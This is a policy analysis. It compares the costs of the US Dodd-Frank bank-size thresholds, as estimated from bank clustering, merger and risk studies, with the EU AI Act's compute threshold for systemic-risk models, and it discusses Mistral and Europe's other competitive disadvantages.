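The EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply to thousands of companies that have never trained a model, while its systemic-risk tier covers only the developers of a few dozen models. Most complaints about the Act's burden concern the high-risk rules, which the Digital Omnibus has already postponed. Those complaints are therefore weak evidence against the compute threshold used for the systemic-risk tier.

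### How much the thresholds cost banks

US regional banks made a similar argument before 2018, claiming that compliance took money away from lending and gave Wall Street banks an advantage. Because banks have a reason to exaggerate that cost, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, inferred it from what banks did instead of asking them. A bank with $10.2 billion in assets will shrink below $10 billion if the rules above that threshold would cost it more than it would lose by shrinking. The more expensive the rules, the more banks will cluster just below the threshold.

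Alvero and colleagues studied the quarterly assets of US banks from mid-2010 to mid-2018. Without a threshold, the number of banks falls fairly smoothly as size increases. Before the Dodd-Frank Act, there were 1.09 banks with $10 billion to $11 billion in assets for every bank with $9 billion to $10 billion. Afterwards there were 0.42. The researchers then calculated how large a tax on profits would have caused the same crowding below $10 billion.

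One study estimated that crossing $10 billion in assets cost a bank 0.41% of its annual profits, and crossing $50 billion cost another 0.11%. A bank with $50 billion in assets earned about $800 million a year, so the combined cost was $4.16 million, roughly the pay of 52 compliance officers. The same method found no cost before the Dodd-Frank Act, and none at $20 billion or $40 billion, where no new rules began.

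The table compares this result with two surveys the researchers cite and with their own test of banks' recorded expenses. Each dollar amount is the corresponding percentage of the same $800 million.

| Method | Share of annual profits | Yearly cost for a $50 billion bank |
|---|---|---|
| Survey by *Bank Director* magazine | 9.9% | $79 million |
| Survey by the American Action Forum, a think tank | 1.8% | $14 million |
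| Estimate from banks' behaviour | 0.52% | $4.2 million |
| Expenses of banks above and below $10 billion | No clear increase | – |

The comparison of expenses probably misses some of the cost. A capital requirement can be expensive without appearing as an expense in a bank's accounts, and the banks that would find the rules most costly may stay below the threshold. The estimate based on banks' behaviour avoids both problems, but it assumes that bank sizes would otherwise follow a smooth curve, and there were few banks near $50 billion to test it on.

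Zywicki (2026), in *Regulatory Tripwires*, misreads this modest estimate by attributing the whole $4.16 million to the $50 billion threshold, which accounted for only about $0.9 million of it. The estimate should also include the money that banks above $10 billion lose to a federal cap on debit card fees, though Zywicki says it does not. The method should capture anything that makes banks avoid the threshold, and Alvero and colleagues name the fee cap as one reason banks still crowded below $10 billion after 2018.

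The effect on the rest of the economy also seems small. In the researchers' model, the Act reduced bank lending by 0.065% and the output of firms that depend on banks by 0.02%. After Congress loosened the rules in 2018, the estimated cost of crossing $10 billion fell by about half and the cost of crossing $50 billion almost disappeared, though the researchers had only a year of data on these changes.

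### Growth and mergers near the bank thresholds

*Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below a threshold grew their assets and loans more slowly and charged more for commercial loans. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, cited the study as evidence that the Dodd-Frank Act might be harming growth.

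The harm to borrowers is less certain than the slower growth. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, also found that banks slowed down near $10 billion, but mainly by taking in deposits more slowly and buying fewer securities. The banks' small-business lending and loan rates did not change noticeably compared with those of other banks. Ballew and colleagues point out that the earlier study looked only at syndicated loans, which groups of banks make jointly and which are concentrated among the largest banks.

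The slowdown was temporary for most banks. Of 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion in assets before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. Banks tended to wait until they could cross the threshold quickly by buying another bank, and the banks they bought were larger and riskier than usual. Bloomberg Law's *Regional Banks Are Ripe for Mergers as DC Warms to Consolidation* (2025) describes the same strategy at the $100 billion and $250 billion thresholds.

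Growth figures from 2010 to 2024 do not suggest that thresholds kept regional banks small. *What Explains Bank Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis?*, by Marsh and Jacobs, found that typical banks with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets grew by 6% to 8% a year over that period, compared with 4.7% for the typical global systemically important bank. But much of the regional banks' growth came from mergers. Four banks that started below $10 billion and had passed $50 billion by the end of 2024 typically grew by 17% a year, but by only about 7% without their mergers.

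The rule changes of 2018 and 2019 are a useful test because they removed one threshold and added others. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework* (2026) uses data from 2016 to 2023. After the change, banks clustered less just below $50 billion and crossed that threshold at roughly twice the previous rate. They began to cluster just below $100 billion and, less noticeably, $250 billion. Even so, five banks crossed $100 billion after the change, up from four before. Inflation and pandemic deposits were also increasing bank assets, so the new rules cannot explain all of the growth.

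Melican and Aitizaz (2021), writing for S&P Global, counted 52 banks above $50 billion in early 2021, up from 39 at the end of 2017. Some of them benefited from their size. The head of Webster Financial, which was about to pass $50 billion by merging with Sterling Bancorp, said a $30 billion bank often had to turn down good lending opportunities with longstanding customers.

The old $50 billion threshold held back New York Community Bancorp's growth, but not all of that growth turned out to be safe. The bank had avoided crossing the threshold for years, then did so in the same quarter that the 2018 Act became law. In 2021 it agreed to buy Flagstar, and its chief executive spoke of growing to $100 billion. In 2024 it had to raise about $1 billion after losses on property loans.

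The law firm Skadden, in *Regulatory Relief May Generate Increased M&A Activity Among Banks* (2019), expected the 2018 Act to lead to more mergers because compliance would cost less. Critics of the Act also expected more mergers and feared them, according to the Richmond Fed. Zywicki, however, blames the thresholds themselves for mergers. These views are compatible, since a threshold can push one bank to merge so it can jump past the line, and keep another from merging so it can stay below. Mergers did not surge after 2018. Marsh and Jacobs put the total at around 200 a year from 2012 to 2020 and only 70 by 2024. The number of US banks fell by 13% between 2020 and 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Banking Analytics* (2026), but the industry had already been consolidating for 35 years, as Labonte and Perkins noted in 2021.

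### The benefits that these studies leave out

If a bank shrinks to avoid a threshold, economists can infer what the rules would have cost it, but not what depositors, borrowers and taxpayers would have gained from a lower risk of failure, because the bank ignores most of that gain when deciding whether to shrink.

*Regulatory Oversight and Bank Risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, 2022) comes closer to measuring the effect on competitiveness. Using data from 2015 to early 2020, it compares banks with $50 billion to $250 billion in assets, which the 2018 Act released from automatic enhanced standards, with banks that had $10 billion to $50 billion. After the Act, the larger banks moved into riskier assets and added more risk to the financial system. They also became more profitable, rose in market value and spent less on compliance. These results support both the industry's claim that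 lighter rules would help these banks compete and opponents' claim that the banks would take more risk.

The comparison is imperfect because the 2018 Act also freed banks with more than $10 billion in assets from running their own stress tests, so the smaller banks had some relief too. Riskier assets do not always lead to bank failures, and the data end three years before Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) collapsed.

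How many failures the rules prevent makes an enormous difference to whether they are worth their cost. Suppose there are 25 banks with $150 billion in assets each, that they earn 1.6% on their assets, as in Alvero and colleagues' study, and that the 0.11% cost of crossing $50 billion applies to them:

25 × $150 billion × 1.6% × 0.11% = $66 million a year

SVB's failure cost the deposit insurance fund about $20 billion by the first estimate. If the rules prevented one such loss every 300 years, the saving would cover their cost. But the Congressional Budget Office had expected the higher threshold to add only $28 million over ten years to the cost of resolving failed banks. By that estimate, the old rules would cost the banks more than 20 times what they saved the government.

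Neither result shows whether the $50 billion threshold was worth its cost. The Budget Office did not count the jobs and businesses lost in a financial crisis, and SVB might have failed under the old rules anyway. Any answer depends on a guess about how many failures the threshold would have prevented.

### What the systemic-risk duties cost an AI developer

Nobody can yet repeat the bank-size study with AI models, because too few developers disclose their training compute. The evidence on AI is therefore limited to forecasts of compliance costs.

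The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) gives the most specific forecast. It estimated that complying with the duties in the European Parliament's draft of the Act, which it considered the heaviest proposed, would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. The Future Society wanted stricter rules than the negotiators were considering, so it had a reason to find low costs, although it described its assumptions as very conservative.

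The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says training a model at the 10^25 threshold costs tens of millions of euros. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million covers only the computing power. If a developer invests €50 million in such a model, The Future Society's range implies compliance costs of €35,000 to €670,000.

The lower figure is hard to believe, since it might not pay one engineer for a year, let alone cover all the tier's duties. If the true cost were ten times the top of the range, or €6.7 million, it would be a serious expense for a start-up but a minor one for a company that spends billions a year on AI. The leading developers already did part of this work voluntarily, so some of the cost would not be new to them.

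Delaying a model's release could cost a developer more than complying with the law. A new model may lead its competitors for only a few months, so it could lose much of its value in Europe if it were released there two months late. But the AI Act does not make developers wait for the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so a delay would come from their own testing or legal caution, unless the Commission used its power to restrict the model.

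### Mistral and its foreign rivals

Mistral appears to be the only European developer that the tier directly burdens. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, a guide for open-source developers, lists Mistral Large 2, OpenAI's GPT-4o and xAI's Grok 4 among the models that meet the threshold. Germany's Aleph Alpha, the other start-up that figured in the 2023 negotiations, is not known to have a model that meets it. Public estimates miss many recent models, so other European developers could also be in the tier.

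Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024, after the EU adopted the threshold, so the prospect of extra duties did not stop it from training and releasing a model of that size. A smaller developer might still decide to stay below the threshold without outsiders knowing.

Moving abroad would not help Mistral much. The Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, so a company in California has the same duties unless it gives up its European customers. Draghi's 2024 report found that, of the start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of more than $1 billion, close to 30% had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. But the tier's duties began only in August 2025, so they cannot explain those moves.

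American developers have the same duties in the EU, so the tier gives them no legal advantage over Mistral there, though their size still lets them absorb fixed costs more easily. A developer that stayed out of Europe could avoid the duties and compete with Mistral elsewhere, but it would lose a large market. Three US states will also have rules for the largest models by January 2027, which narrows the difference between the US and the EU.

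In banking, foreign competition is a weak argument for raising the US threshold. Regional banks lend mainly to American customers, and the Dodd-Frank standards also covered the large US operations of foreign banks. The argument is stronger for global banks, which compete for the same clients in New York and London. In January 2025 the Bank of England delayed its version of the Basel capital rules by a year, citing competitiveness and uncertainty about what the United States would do. If each country waits for the others, all can end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen on their own.

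### Other causes of Europe's lag

OpenAI and Google already had more powerful models than any European company when negotiators agreed on the systemic-risk tier in December 2023. The tier therefore did not cause that gap, though it could make the gap harder to close.

Draghi himself puts most of the blame on factors other than oversight. His 2024 report estimated that the EU needed an extra €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year. In a 2025 speech, he said the EU still had no clear plan to pay for the investment it needed (The Brussels Times, *EU falls behind on growth a year after Draghi report*, 2025). Training a leading model takes a great deal of capital, which American developers can raise more easily. The €6.7 million in the example above is small compared with the sums they raise.

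Expensive electricity is another disadvantage, because data centres use a lot of it. The 2024 report found that EU companies paid two to three times as much for power as their American competitors. EUCLIME's *Mario Draghi one year after his report on EU competitiveness* (2025) records Draghi's complaint that prices were still high and that countries were modernizing their grids too slowly. It adds that the EU had carried out only a small share of more than 300 recommendations.

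Europe's market is also fragmented. A start-up that expands from France to Germany or Poland may have to deal with different national rules and authorities, while an American company starts with a large home market. Regulation contributes to this problem, but much of that regulation has nothing to do with AI. According to research Draghi cited, EU data protection law had raised the cost of data by about 20% for European firms compared with American ones. That law covers companies of every size, so it could hold back far more European firms than a threshold that only Mistral is known to have crossed.

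### Whether trust and stability help firms compete

Defenders of oversight reply that trust and stability are also advantages, and there is some support for this in banking. Depositors are less likely to run on a bank they trust, and a bank that survives a recession can keep lending when its competitors cannot. Several of the earlier studies that Chronopoulos and colleagues review link strict supervision to lower risk, though others find the relationship less certain.

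But lower risk does not necessarily help a bank win business. The banks that Congress released from heightened oversight in 2018 became more profitable and more valuable, so investors evidently did not see lighter oversight as a handicap. But investors can be wrong about this for years, as with SVB, whose shareholders benefited from its rapid growth until it failed.

There is much less evidence for this argument in AI. Polls show that many people worry about the technology, but they don't show that customers prefer a model because its developer must assess systemic risks. Even if customers did, American developers with the same duties would benefit as much as Mistral, so the tier would not give European companies an advantage.

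The case for heightened oversight is stronger for the industry as a whole. A serious accident with one company's model could turn customers and governments against all AI developers, just as SVB's failure made depositors worry about other banks. Duties that prevented such an accident would be worth far more to the other developers than they cost. This is plausible, but it depends on how much the duties reduce the chance of an accident, which nobody has measured.
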